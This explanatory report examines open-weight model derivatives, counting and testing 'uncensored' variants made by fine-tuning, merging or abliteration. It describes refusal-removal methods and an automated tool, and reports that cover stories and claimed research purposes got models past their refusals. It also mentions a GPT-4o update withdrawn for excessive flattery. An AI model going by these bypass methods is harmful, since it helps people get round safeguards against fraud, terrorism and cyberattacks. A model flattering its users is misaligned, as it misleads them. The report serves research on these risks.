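# What derivative fine-tunes of open-weight models reveal about whose values prevail

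## Open-weight models, their derivatives, and what it means for values to prevail

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Some developers also publish their training data and code, but many publish only the weights. These are enough for other people to make a derivative by retraining the model, combining it with another, editing it or compressing it, and then to publish the result. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, listed 1.86 million models of all kinds when Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg mapped it for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025).

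Publishing a model's weights takes control away from the developer. A company that serves a model only from its own computers can alter or withdraw it, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it rolled back a GPT-4o update that outside testers had found excessively flattering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that case with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over three million downloads a month and which the company cannot recall. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could retrain the model to get past its refusals and that OpenAI would be unable to revoke their access. The developer's choices about what a model refuses to do and which opinions it expresses are therefore only a starting point. Evidence is needed to establish how far other people depart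 from it and whether anyone uses what they make.

### How a model is made, and where its values enter

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. For the version with 32 billion parameters (individual weights), pretraining and two shorter follow-up stages took about 47 of the 56 days of work.

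The people who select a model's training documents make the first choice about its values, often without treating it as one. Sometimes the choice is deliberate, as when OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the training text for gpt-oss. A model that never learned a fact cannot supply it, even if it doesn't refuse the request.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains it further on a much smaller set of sample conversations in which an assistant answers well. The people who write or select those answers decide what counts as a good answer, including when the assistant should decline and what it should say about abortion or immigration. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that this stage generally sets the positions a model takes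 and that later stages seldom change them.

The next stage, preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers to the same question, with one marked as better. In the older method, developers train a separate model to score answers as human judges would, then adjust the language model to earn high scores. The newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the scoring model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer over the rejected one, measured against the model before this stage began. Both methods depend on someone's judgement of which answer is better. Many developers also add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where the choice of values is less direct.

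The order of these later stages varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows three openly documented models stage by stage. One of them, OLMo 2, went through preference optimisation before reinforcement learning. Another, Apertus 1.5, went through reinforcement learning first, then preference optimisation and a final alignment stage.

Everything after pretraining took about nine days for Olmo 3, so the stages that set the model's manners and opinions cost far less than the pretraining that gave it its knowledge. This is a large part of why outsiders can redo those stages. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it should not be pictured as a removable filter on a neutral core.

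### Kinds of derivative

Hugging Face recognises four relations between a derivative and its base model, the model it starts from.

| Kind | What its maker does | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Trains the base model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples | They change throughout or in part |
| Adapter | Trains a small add-on file | The base weights stay as they were; the user loads both |
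| Merge | Combines the weights of two or more models, with no new training data | A blend replaces the originals |
| Quantised copy | Stores the weights at lower precision | They keep roughly the same values and take up less memory |

According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, the uploader names the base model in the description file, and the site infers how the two models are related unless the uploader specifies this. Family trees that researchers draw from this information therefore leave out any base model that an uploader didn't name.

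Anyone can turn an adapter into a full copy by merging it into its base model and publishing the two as one file. Quantisation is the least ambitious of the four, since people who make quantised copies normally want the same model on cheaper hardware. OpenAI stores most of gpt-oss at 4.25 bits per weight, so the smaller version runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Laufer and colleagues traced 146 derivatives of IBM's language model Granite 3.1 over five generations. Eighteen descend directly from IBM's model, of which five are fine-tunes and thirteen are quantised copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own. Someone who downloads a fifth-generation derivative is using a model that several strangers may have altered in turn.

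What makers call an "uncensored" variant is a derivative that someone has deliberately altered so that it rarely refuses requests. They can do this by fine-tuning, merging or abliteration. Abliteration edits a model's weights to suppress refusal without retraining the model. It targets only refusal but can also affect other behavior.

### From developer to user

Suppose a company releases the weights of a model called Heron. Until release, the company controls the training documents, sample conversations, preference pairs and licence. Afterwards, it can publish a better version and try to enforce the licence, but it cannot patch the copies on other people's machines.

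A modifier downloads Heron and fine-tunes it on conversations she chose. She can change what it refuses, what it says about politics and how it talks. She can't see most of what Heron absorbed in pretraining unless the company published the data, and she probably leaves it unchanged. She uploads the result as Heron-Free.

A redistributor, an account that repackages other people's models, converts Heron-Free into compressed files that run on a laptop. Redistributors don't train models, but they do choose which ones to convert. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), a survey of how uncensored variants spread, reports that one large redistributor selected models by uncensoring-related keywords, while another took public requests. Once several accounts and sites host copies, deleting the modifier's upload leaves the other copies online.

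The files packaged with a model can also change its behaviour by accident. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, found that an abliterated version of Google's Gemma came with an outdated chat template, the file that arranges a conversation into the form a model expects. The template garbled the model's standing instructions, so Fafuła had to discard the run and collect the data again.

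The hosting platform decides whether Heron-Free stays online and how easily people find it. It can attach a warning or take the files down, but it cannot delete copies people have already downloaded. A platform's defaults also affect which models people use. 10a Labs attributes the popularity of Dolphin, an uncensored model family, mainly to its place in the standard catalogue of Ollama, a tool that installs a model with a single command.

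An application builder puts Heron-Free inside a product and writes its system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. The builder may also add filters that block certain inputs or outputs. Some developers train their models to prioritize instructions in the system prompt. In gpt-oss, system instructions take priority over the application developer's, and both take priority over the user's.

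The user comes last in the chain and chooses the application, the wording and the language of the question. A user who runs the model locally also has the builder's powers and can switch off any external filter. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that each party in such a chain controls some components and often can see little of the others.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) stresses that real organisations occupy more than one place in the chain. The company Venice.ai, for example, both commissioned an uncensored derivative of a Mistral model from Dolphin's creator and sells access to uncensored models. Community redistributors have since repackaged the commissioned model 73 times. Governments are outside the chain and influence it through law, most easily where a company with an address is involved.

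### Refusals, stances and decisions

"Values" can mean at least three things in a language model, and much of the confusion about uncensored models comes from treating them as one.

The simplest case is a refusal, where someone asks for something and the model declines. A stance is the position a model takes on a contested question. Bhatia and colleagues measure it by asking a model many questions on a topic, sorting the answers into support, neutral and oppose, and averaging the probabilities. A decision is what the model picks when considerations conflict and it has to advise or act, for instance when a user asks whether to report a colleague. The model may weigh these considerations without ever stating an opinion.

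*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that the values models state differ from those reflected in their decisions. The study gave ten leading models a standard psychological questionnaire about values, then had them choose between courses of action in 3,000 dilemmas drawn from Reddit. The correlation between the values in a model's questionnaire answers and those in its choices averaged 0.32, compared with 0.41 for the human participants. Each correlation covers only ten broad values, so the figures are rough, but a questionnaire is clearly a poor substitute for observing what a model chooses.

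A model can also stop refusing questions without changing its stance on them. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) compared Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with an abliterated version by asking both about Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. China requires public AI services to "adhere to the core socialist values", and a user in Taiwan might hope that an uncensored copy would be free of the official line.

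The original model refused 26 of 243 open questions, including 23 of the 27 about 1989. The abliterated version refused none. When asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, however, the abliterated version still answered yes with a probability of 0.77 in Traditional Chinese characters (0.92 for the original), 0.98 in Simplified characters (1.00 for the original) and 0.80 in English (0.90 for the original).

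The edit moved Qwen's stances somewhat. Ko scores each model from −1 (consistent agreement with Beijing's position) to +1 (consistent agreement with the position of the Republic of China, Taiwan's formal name). On sovereignty, the abliterated Qwen rose from −0.07 to +0.20 in Traditional characters and from −0.36 to −0.15 in Simplified, and on 1989 it rose further. The edit therefore removed the refusals and shifted the model's general lean, but the central claim remained. In a second pair, built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, abliteration changed the scores by 0.06 at most, although the original Bolt had refused only one question. Ko sits in Taiwan's legislature and has a political interest in the subject, but the refusal counts and probabilities do not depend on accepting Ko's view of Taiwan's status.

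Bolt also shows that a model can take a stance that nobody chose. NVIDIA is an American company, yet its unmodified model affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic with probability 0.91 in Simplified characters and 0.06 in Traditional ones. Ko found that web pages in Simplified characters use Beijing's terms for Taiwan 3.7 times as often as pages in Traditional characters. The training text is therefore a plausible source of the model's answer, but Ko did not trace the answer to particular data.

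Abliteration can change a model's decisions even on tasks it doesn't refuse. Fafuła had two models, a Gemma and a Qwen, and an abliterated version of each predict whether 60 Warsaw shares would rise or fall over 18 successive weeks. No model refused any of the 21,600 calls. Given identical evidence, the abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Optimism about share prices is a disposition rather than a moral value, but it changed when someone edited the models for an unrelated purpose.

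### Four tests of whose values prevail

To say that someone's values prevail in open-weight models could mean four different things, and each calls for its own evidence.

One test of whose values prevail is which variants exist. If modifiers have published many uncensored or politically altered versions of Heron, the developer has failed to keep its choices in force everywhere. We can apply this test by counting published models, but the count gives a model that nobody ever ran the same weight as one in daily use.

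A second test is which variants people use, usually measured by downloads. Researchers can credit a download of a quantised copy to either the redistributor or the maker of the base model, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) treats both methods as valid. In its ranking of accounts by downloads of models from the year to August 2025, a community that repackages other people's models came first with 16.4%, ahead of the Chinese developer DeepSeek with 9.6%. Crediting the base models instead would shift that community's downloads to the original makers. Use also need not follow supply. 10a Labs found that applications built on uncensored models began to grow months before production of the models surged.

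The third test is how the variants behave, with refusals, stances and decisions tested separately. It also matters whether the tester examines the bare model or the finished product. When Ko gave the abliterated Qwen a four-sentence system prompt stating Taiwan's position, its sovereignty score in Simplified characters rose from −0.15 to +0.95. The prompt supplied the facts the questions asked about, so this measures how readily the model follows instructions. Users of such a product would still encounter the application builder's position.

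Retraining a model on balanced opinions can override an earlier trainer's choices or leave them largely intact. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 to lean towards the majority answers of Democrats or of Republicans in American surveys. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on evenly mixed opinions brought even strongly partisan copies back to about the middle. Direct preference optimisation on an equally balanced mixture left them about as partisan as before.

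Each of the four tests could produce a different result for Heron. A count of variants would favour the modifiers if uncensored variants outnumbered the official versions, but a count of downloads would still favour the developer if most people ran a plain quantised copy of the original. The uncensored variants might also answer every question yet repeat the developer's stance on the contested ones, until further fine-tuning removed that stance too. The following sections apply all four tests because none can substitute for the others.

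## Counts of derivative models: what is made, copied and downloaded

Anyone can query Hugging Face's catalogue, so researchers can count published models far more easily than they can test them or watch people use them. Most of the available numbers are therefore about which variants exist rather than which ones people use.

### Family trees

Laufer and colleagues collected the metadata of every public model on the site, which records its licence, languages, task and declared parent. They linked each derivative to its declared parent to build family trees, a few of them almost 40 generations deep. They also collected model cards, the pages that describe models, for the two-thirds of models that had one.

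One study measured family resemblance by treating a model's metadata as its DNA. It gave more weight to terms that were frequent in a model's labels and rare across the site, then compared the weighted terms of two models. Fine-tunes from the same family were much more alike than models picked at random.

Laufer and colleagues found, surprisingly, that two fine-tunes of the same parent, called siblings, have more similar labels than a fine-tune and its parent. If developers changed labels at random, siblings would be less similar, because each would differ from the parent by one set of changes and from its sibling by two. Separate developers tend to change the same base model in the same direction. Shared software probably explains part of this, since about 30% of derivatives have cards that contain "automatically generated" or a variant of the phrase. The resemblance is also only in labels,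 so a fine-tune could keep all its parent's labels and still give opposite answers about abortion.

Licences matter more for the question of values, because they set out what a developer forbids others to do with the model. The licence label changed in 15% of 320,065 links between parent and child models, mostly from restrictive company licences towards permissive ones. The researchers found an order for the 20 most common licences in which 84% of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one, compared with about half if the changes were random. Google's licence for its Gemma models came first in that order, which makes it the most likely to be replaced. It requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, and it forbids sexually explicit uses. Apache 2.0 and MIT, the labels that most often replace it, have neither condition.

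Laufer and colleagues suggest that a preference for openness outweighs any fear of enforcement. That may be right, but someone who picks a familiar licence from the site's standard list has not necessarily read the original model's licence. In 85% of links between a model and its derivative, the derivative kept the developer's licence label.

Base models with large families usually list many languages, while their fine-tunes list one or a few, most often English. A parent model's card is also about twice as long as its child's, so the people furthest from the original developer tend to have the least information about the model they are running.

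### Which kinds people download

A catalogue entry is very easy to create, and most entries attract little interest. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, obtained the site's internal record of weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. The record counts at most one download per user, per model, per day. They dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000, out of 1.88 million, accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. Paid annotators then determined how the 2,875 most popular models were made.

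| How the model was made | Share of downloads, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the kind that produces adapters | 6.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Instruction fine-tuning | 2.5% | 4.1% | 6.5% |
| Merging | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The shares cover image and audio models as well as text. The row for instruction fine-tuning includes developers' own official chat versions, so it overstates what outsiders made. Even so, quantised copies grew fastest. The share of merges, which hobbyists discuss a good deal, fell.

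Three communities that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for more than 22% of downloads of models released in the year to August 2025. This appears to favour the original developers, because a plain repackaged copy answers much as the original does. But a compressed copy of an uncensored variant also counts as a quantised model, and the table does not separate such copies from compressed originals.

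Crediting downloads to the base model instead introduces a different distortion. According to a revised version of the study, Longpre and colleagues trace declared parents back to the root of the tree, and where a model has several parents, they follow only the first one listed. A merge of a Meta model with an Alibaba model therefore counts entirely for the company whose model the uploader listed first. Their data also leave out models that were deleted or made private before collection, which is a drawback for anyone interested in uncensored variants.

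Automated software inflates raw download counts. Some programs download an old model every time their tests run, and Longpre and colleagues correct for this by counting only downloads in a model's first year. *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), The AI Wire's summary of the platform's own mid-year report, shows the size of the problem. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022 and none from 2026. One small model, which turns sentences into numbers so that software can compare them, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Because it can't express opinions or refuse requests, its popularity is irrelevant to whose values prevail.

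Company totals need the same caution. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's open models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's during 2026. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion for the entire site over five years. The site has grown, but the 3 billion and 2.2 billion figures almost certainly come from different ways of counting.

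Derivatives are no easier to count. In March 2026, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reported more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family, or over 200,000 if every model tagged "Qwen" is included. Hugging Face's August figure, quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, was 151,448, with Google next at 82,506. Alibaba claimed over 300,000 that month. On any of these counts, Qwen has more derivatives than any other family. Alibaba does little of this work itself. According to The AI Wire, the Qwen team published 54 of the 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into a compressed format for personal computers.

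### Uncensored variants

None of these totals separates out the models that someone altered to change their values. 10a Labs tried to count one such group, the uncensored variants. It searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese terms, and checked everything that 15 prolific producers had published. This produced 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 then classified them and rejected 30% as false matches.

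The remaining 12,360 repositories, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, break down as follows:

- 3,471 original uncensored models
- 8,164 compressed copies of such models
- 547 merges
- 178 datasets for removing safeguards.

The study's headline figure is an average of 2.4 copies per original. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, an average of more than nine each. Without that producer, the overall average falls to a little under two.

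Largely separate groups of accounts make these models and repackage them. The study found at least 1,055 accounts that produce uncensored models, 61% of which had published exactly one, and at least 1,011 that repackage them. Only 24% of the producers also repackage. Repackaging is much more concentrated than production, with three accounts responsible for 52% of all copies.

Two of the three accounts are the redistributors described earlier, one working from public requests and the other from keywords. The smallest account converts models of every sort, over 26,000 in all, and does not seem to select for the 364 uncensored ones among them. Its owner claims to be on the largest account's team, so the three accounts may be two operations. A few people with conversion scripts do more than most of the thousand producers to determine which uncensored models are easy to run.

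#### After an automated tool appeared

In November 2025, a developer released a free tool that automates the removal of refusals, which had previously taken some technical knowledge. Producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before its release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to 1,055. Of the people who used the tool, 49% published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who relied on fine-tuning.

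The tool accounts for only part of the increase. 10a Labs attributes 54% of new originals in early 2026 to it, which leaves around 155 a month not attributed to it, well above the old average of 89. Production may already have been rising. Some of the remainder may also have been made with the tool but not labelled as such, since 38% of all originals have no label identifying the specific tool or technique used.

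NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, broadcast in May 2026, found over 6,000 abliterated models listed on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. The total number of models on the site roughly doubled during 2025, so abliterated models were increasing considerably faster than models in general. The tool's developer told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable from an AI model, and that this stifles intellectual life. His purpose, at least, is to take that decision away from the companies.

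#### Whose models people uncensor

Models with a Chinese base made up 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. The share has since moved between 43% and 51%. Qwen accounts for 80% of the Chinese-based total. 10a Labs attributes the shift to availability, because Qwen is widely used for everything. The choices of individual producers support this explanation. The most prolific producer working from Chinese models uses them for 61% of its bases, while two other leading producers use Western models for 83% and 69% of theirs.

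About half of new uncensored models therefore start from a base model whose developer is subject to Chinese content rules. Ko's tests of an abliterated Qwen, described earlier, suggest that removing the refusals may not remove the positions learned under those rules.

#### What survives a takedown

A platform could remove half the copies by closing three accounts. 10a Labs argues that removing a producer's original achieves little because the copies stay online, as happened with Heron-Free. After the researchers had gathered their data, one of the three big repackaging accounts disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies. The researchers do not say who removed it.

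10a Labs reports that these models persist as copies elsewhere, but it does not recount them. The claim is plausible, and hard to doubt for models that other accounts had copied many times, but it is uncertain for less popular ones. The average was 2.4 copies and the spread was very uneven, so some of the 936 may have been the only compressed version anyone had published. Searching for each of them by name on the main sites would show whether copies remain.

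### Half of one percent

The 12,360 uncensored repositories equal 0.51% of the 2.43 million public models on Hugging Face at the start of 2026 and 0.42% of the 2.96 million there in August. If only original models count, the share is about 0.14%. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) gives a total of more than 3 million public models in September.

This is a small fraction, but the denominator includes speech recognisers, image generators, robot controllers and abandoned student projects, very few of which had refusals to remove. It is fairer to compare uncensored Qwen models with all Qwen derivatives. The study's percentages imply roughly 3,800 uncensored Qwen repositories, which is 2% or 3.4% of Qwen derivatives, depending on which of the platform's two totals for March 2026 is used. Even in the family that modifiers use most, about 97% of derivatives were made for other reasons,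 or at least are not labelled as uncensored.

These counts don't measure use. If the modifier from the earlier example uploads Heron-Free and redistributors add three compressed copies, the site gains four repositories. A thousand hobbyists trying the model would add a thousand downloads, while a company that downloads one copy and builds it into an application with fifty thousand customers would add only one.

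Because downloads are concentrated in a few repositories, the number of models is an even weaker guide to use. The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of repositories receive 99.2% of all downloads. That is about 44,000 repositories, so all 12,360 uncensored ones could be among them, or almost none. 10a Labs reports no download figures that would settle this. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads ever made. This sets a rough ceiling for the 41% of uncensored repositories that hold models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which can account for only part of the remaining 17%.

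How much a half-percent share matters depends on whether the concern is what people can find or what most people encounter. Someone who wants a model that will not refuse needs to find only one, and thousands are available, so developers have failed to control refusals for such users. The share is nearly useless for estimating what most users of open-weight models encounter unless it is combined with download counts, and even those would be only a proxy.

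The total is probably the right order of magnitude, even though 10a Labs ran its classifier once, had no human check a sample, and did not measure how many models it wrongly included or missed. Lin, Li and colleagues counted about 11,000 in 2025 using a different method, a neural network trained on a map of links between models, and Sokhansanj counted 8,608 that year. A more serious problem is that the keyword search can find only models whose makers advertise them. It would miss a derivative that someone had quietly trained towards a party's or a government's views, with its refusals left in place.

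### What people run open models for

Direct evidence of use is harder to find. Model-routing services, which pass a customer's request to whichever model the customer selects, keep logs of real requests. *The ATOM Report* (2026) covers market share in this hosted use alongside downloads and derivatives, and reports that Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads in August 2025. Longpre and colleagues considered using logs from OpenRouter, the best-known router, but decided against it because they thought its users and selection of models were too limited and its figures were skewed towards models that are hard to access elsewhere.

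Router logs would also undercount uncensored models, which matter to the question of values. The logs cover only requests sent through the router, and people who want an uncensored model often want privacy too, and run it at home. Hosted services do sell some uncensored models, so the logs would include some of their use, but the size of the undercount is unknown. Open models also get less use than closed ones. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate by Nagle and Yue (2025) that closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue.

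Applications are the next best evidence, because a developer who writes software around a model presumably expects someone to run it. 10a Labs searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 projects that build in, recommend or default to an uncensored model. The Dolphin family of models powers 30% of them. General chatbots make up 37% of the projects, and cybersecurity tools and document processing 16% each. Sexual role-play and storytelling account for less than 6%, though they are often assumed to be the main use.

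The classifier marked 411 of these projects (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous. The malicious category covered tools for hacking, fraud and writing malware, but also anything whose content "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which is a much looser standard. The classifier marked no applications as harmless, although one in six processes documents. The 25% is best taken as an estimate of how many developers built a tool for a purpose that most model developers would refuse. Like the rest of the classification, it has not been validated.

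The share also counts each project equally, regardless of how many people use it. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), an average of seven each. More than a third of the stars belonged to 109 projects built on one producer's models. Most of the others probably have few users besides their authors.

Developers were starting about 30 of these projects a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, and this growth began before the surge in production. In their instructions, 43% of the projects mention Ollama and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. What developers adopt seems to depend more on convenience than on supply.

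The rest of the evidence is anecdotal. NPR found people on the social network X who said they used abliterated models to make pornography, and a member of a cybercrime forum who recommended the automated tool to someone planning scam calls. The head of an AI security company told NPR that such models also help catch criminals and do security research. Nobody can say how common these uses are, because a model on a personal computer works offline and sends its developer no record of what users ask it.

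## Tests of uncensored variants against the models they came from

A model labeled "uncensored" has to be tested to find out whether it behaves as its maker intended. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on the same 50 unsafe requests. It also reports download figures for uncensored models as a group, which the counts in the previous section don't include.

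Sokhansanj wrote a program that searched the names, tags and descriptions of models on Hugging Face for 18 terms, including "uncensored", "abliterated", "roleplay" and "unlock". After removing image generators, speech recognisers and other models that don't produce text, he had 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025. "Roleplay" and "unlock" could match models whose makers never altered the refusals, and his filters sorted models by type rather than purpose. The 8,608, like 10a Labs' candidates before screening, therefore probably include a fair number of ordinary models.

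### Downloads

The repositories had 43.1 million downloads in total, excluding about a tenth for which no figure was available. One ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. If downloads measure whose values prevail, the official models are far ahead. But one person can account for many downloads, for example by running a model on a new rented machine each week. Including hosted services probably wouldn't change this comparison much, since in October 2025 Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter.

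The top five accounts supply 60.6% of downloads, and the top 20 supply 85.8%. (The paper's abstract gives the 60% as the share of the "top 5%" of providers, but the body makes clear that the figure is for five accounts.) The busiest account, a redistributor, had 18.5% of the repositories and 21.5% of all downloads (9.2 million).

Sokhansanj also concludes that people mostly ignore compressed copies, which make up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads. The download share is probably too low. It amounts to about 4.4 million downloads, less than half of what the busiest account alone received, and all seven of that account's models in Sokhansanj's test are compressed copies. Sokhansanj counted a repository as full precision if its description didn't indicate the precision, so many compressed copies were probably put in the wrong group. Redistributors may therefore matter much more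 than the 10.1% suggests.

### Twenty variants and fifty requests

To choose models for testing, Sokhansanj ranked candidates within each family by size, gave extra weight to recent releases, and kept those that could run on high-end consumer hardware. The sample covers the main families and several ways of removing refusals, but it leans towards large models. The smallest have about 14 billion parameters, while the most common size in the collection, with around 1,750 repositories, is 8.1 billion. Sokhansanj calls the results indicative, which seems right.

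DeepSeek's R1 model drafted the requests and Sokhansanj revised them by hand. He avoided the standard safety test sets because the people who modified the models may have used those questions to train refusals away. The requests cover harmful instructions, prejudice, misinformation and breaches of European or Chinese regulations. Three tried to talk the model out of its restrictions, and the rest were direct. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted each answer into one of six categories, and Sokhansanj counted an answer as compliant if it fully or partly fulfilled the request.

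The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. One unmodified model, a small DeepSeek model built on Qwen, complied with 39%, while the other four averaged about 14%.

These figures are averages for two groups rather than before-and-after results for each model. Judging by their names, only four of the 20 variants were made from one of the five unmodified models. Differences between model families could therefore explain some of the 60-point gap, though it is far too wide for them to be the main explanation.

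Size made little difference to compliance. The sixth most compliant model had about 14 billion parameters and ranked above several much larger ones, and the second most compliant had been compressed to five bits per weight. The method seemed to matter more. The most compliant model was a merge, and models that had been abliterated and then fine-tuned also ranked near the top. With 20 models made in different ways by different people, the comparison could easily miss a modest effect of size. Still, people who can only run a mid-sized model don't appear to get more refusals.

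#### Unsafe by whose standards

Almost half of the requests concern Chinese regulations, and some of these would be ordinary political speech elsewhere. They include requests for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, a post questioning the Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution, and advice on organising an unauthorised strike. A model that writes the poem gets the same mark as one that helps with a fraud. The 80.0% therefore includes both harms that nearly everyone would recognise and violations of one government's rules.

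Compliance with harmful instructions, a category that includes fraud, rose from almost zero to more than 75%, so the main finding doesn't depend on the political requests.

Sokhansanj also breaks the results down by region and by the country where the base model originated, but the samples are too small to show much. The unmodified models' 30% compliance with European misinformation requests represents three of ten answers, from two requests put to each of five models. The figures for modified DeepSeek models come from only two models. Sokhansanj suggests that Western developers train their models more deeply on matters that European law covers than on Chinese concerns. That may be true, but establishing it would take a much larger test.

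### Terrorism and cyberattacks

In 2026, the organisation Tech Against Terrorism piloted its own benchmark. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, on 26 kinds of terrorist misuse. Each test was a single question with no follow-up. Two of the models were uncensored variants that outsiders had published, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of answers were full refusals, and in another 15% the model warned about the request but still answered it.

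The models that still had their safeguards varied widely, and being open-weight did not by itself make a model more willing to help. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, and Claude, Anthropic's closed model, ranked as the two safest.

In the pilot, models also received requests for the same content under different stated purposes. They complied 17% of the time when the user admitted a harmful aim and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research. Many refusals therefore depended on what users said about themselves, which a model cannot check.

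Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, before and after abliteration removed its refusals. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete cyberattacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blogger's summary of the assessment, a cover story got the model to comply in 64% of trials with no change to its weights, and after abliteration it complied in every trial.

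On a separate measure, Vonk reports that the model's refusal rate for clearly harmful requests fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12%. The modification cost Anthropic about $4,400 in computing, a trivial sum for a company, but running the modified model still takes data-centre hardware.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in showing that open weights are dangerous. It says the model was released "without meaningful safeguards", which is harsh for a model that originally refused more than nine in ten clearly harmful requests. Zhipu says it held the weights back for two weeks to finish its safety work. The phrase is fair if it means the safeguards were easy to get around, but misleading if it means there weren't any.

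The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GLM-5.3 separately. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks and put it about four months behind the best American models. These findings support Anthropic's claim about the model's abilities but don't show how easily someone can remove its refusals.

Taken with the terrorism pilot, the 64% suggests that abliteration often removes a barrier that a determined user could already get around by inventing a story. The developer's rule was closer to "refuse people who admit to a bad purpose" than to "never help with this". Abliteration still matters because the user no longer needs the story, and the model answers even requests that openly state a harmful purpose.

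### Automatic judges, and whether the answers are any good

All the compliance figures depend on what counts as helping. Sokhansanj's study used GPT-5 to judge this. He chose it after labelling 300 answers himself and checking how often five candidate judges agreed with his labels.

| Judge | Chose the same one of six categories | Agreed on whether the model complied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.3% | 99.7% |
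| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 97.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.0% | 94.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled to 70 billion parameters) | 71.7% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.3% | 68.3% |

The choice of judge matters, because Llama's judgments of compliance differed from Sokhansanj's on nearly a third of the answers, and a study that relied on Llama could have reported quite different rates. GPT-5's agreement with him is very high for a task with six categories, which shows that it applies the categories as he does. But he was the only human annotator, and a second person might have drawn the line elsewhere, particularly between partial and evasive answers. Such a disagreement could change the order of individual models, but no reasonable one would close a gap of 60 points.

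A judge of compliance also doesn't check whether an answer would work. A model may comply with a request but give wrong instructions, and a small model is more likely to do so than a large one. Sokhansanj argues that people who modify models don't have to sacrifice capability to remove safeguards. His evidence is that only 2.6% of the modified models' answers were nonsense and 0.6% were errors. That rules out models that no longer produce coherent text, but a fluent answer can still be useless. The finding that size hardly matters therefore applies to compliance, not to how much help a user would get.

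Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure usefulness by comparing answers with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar amount of time. By that standard, about a third of all answers gave real assistance. That figure covers all the models tested, most of which had their safeguards, so it doesn't show how useful the two uncensored variants were.

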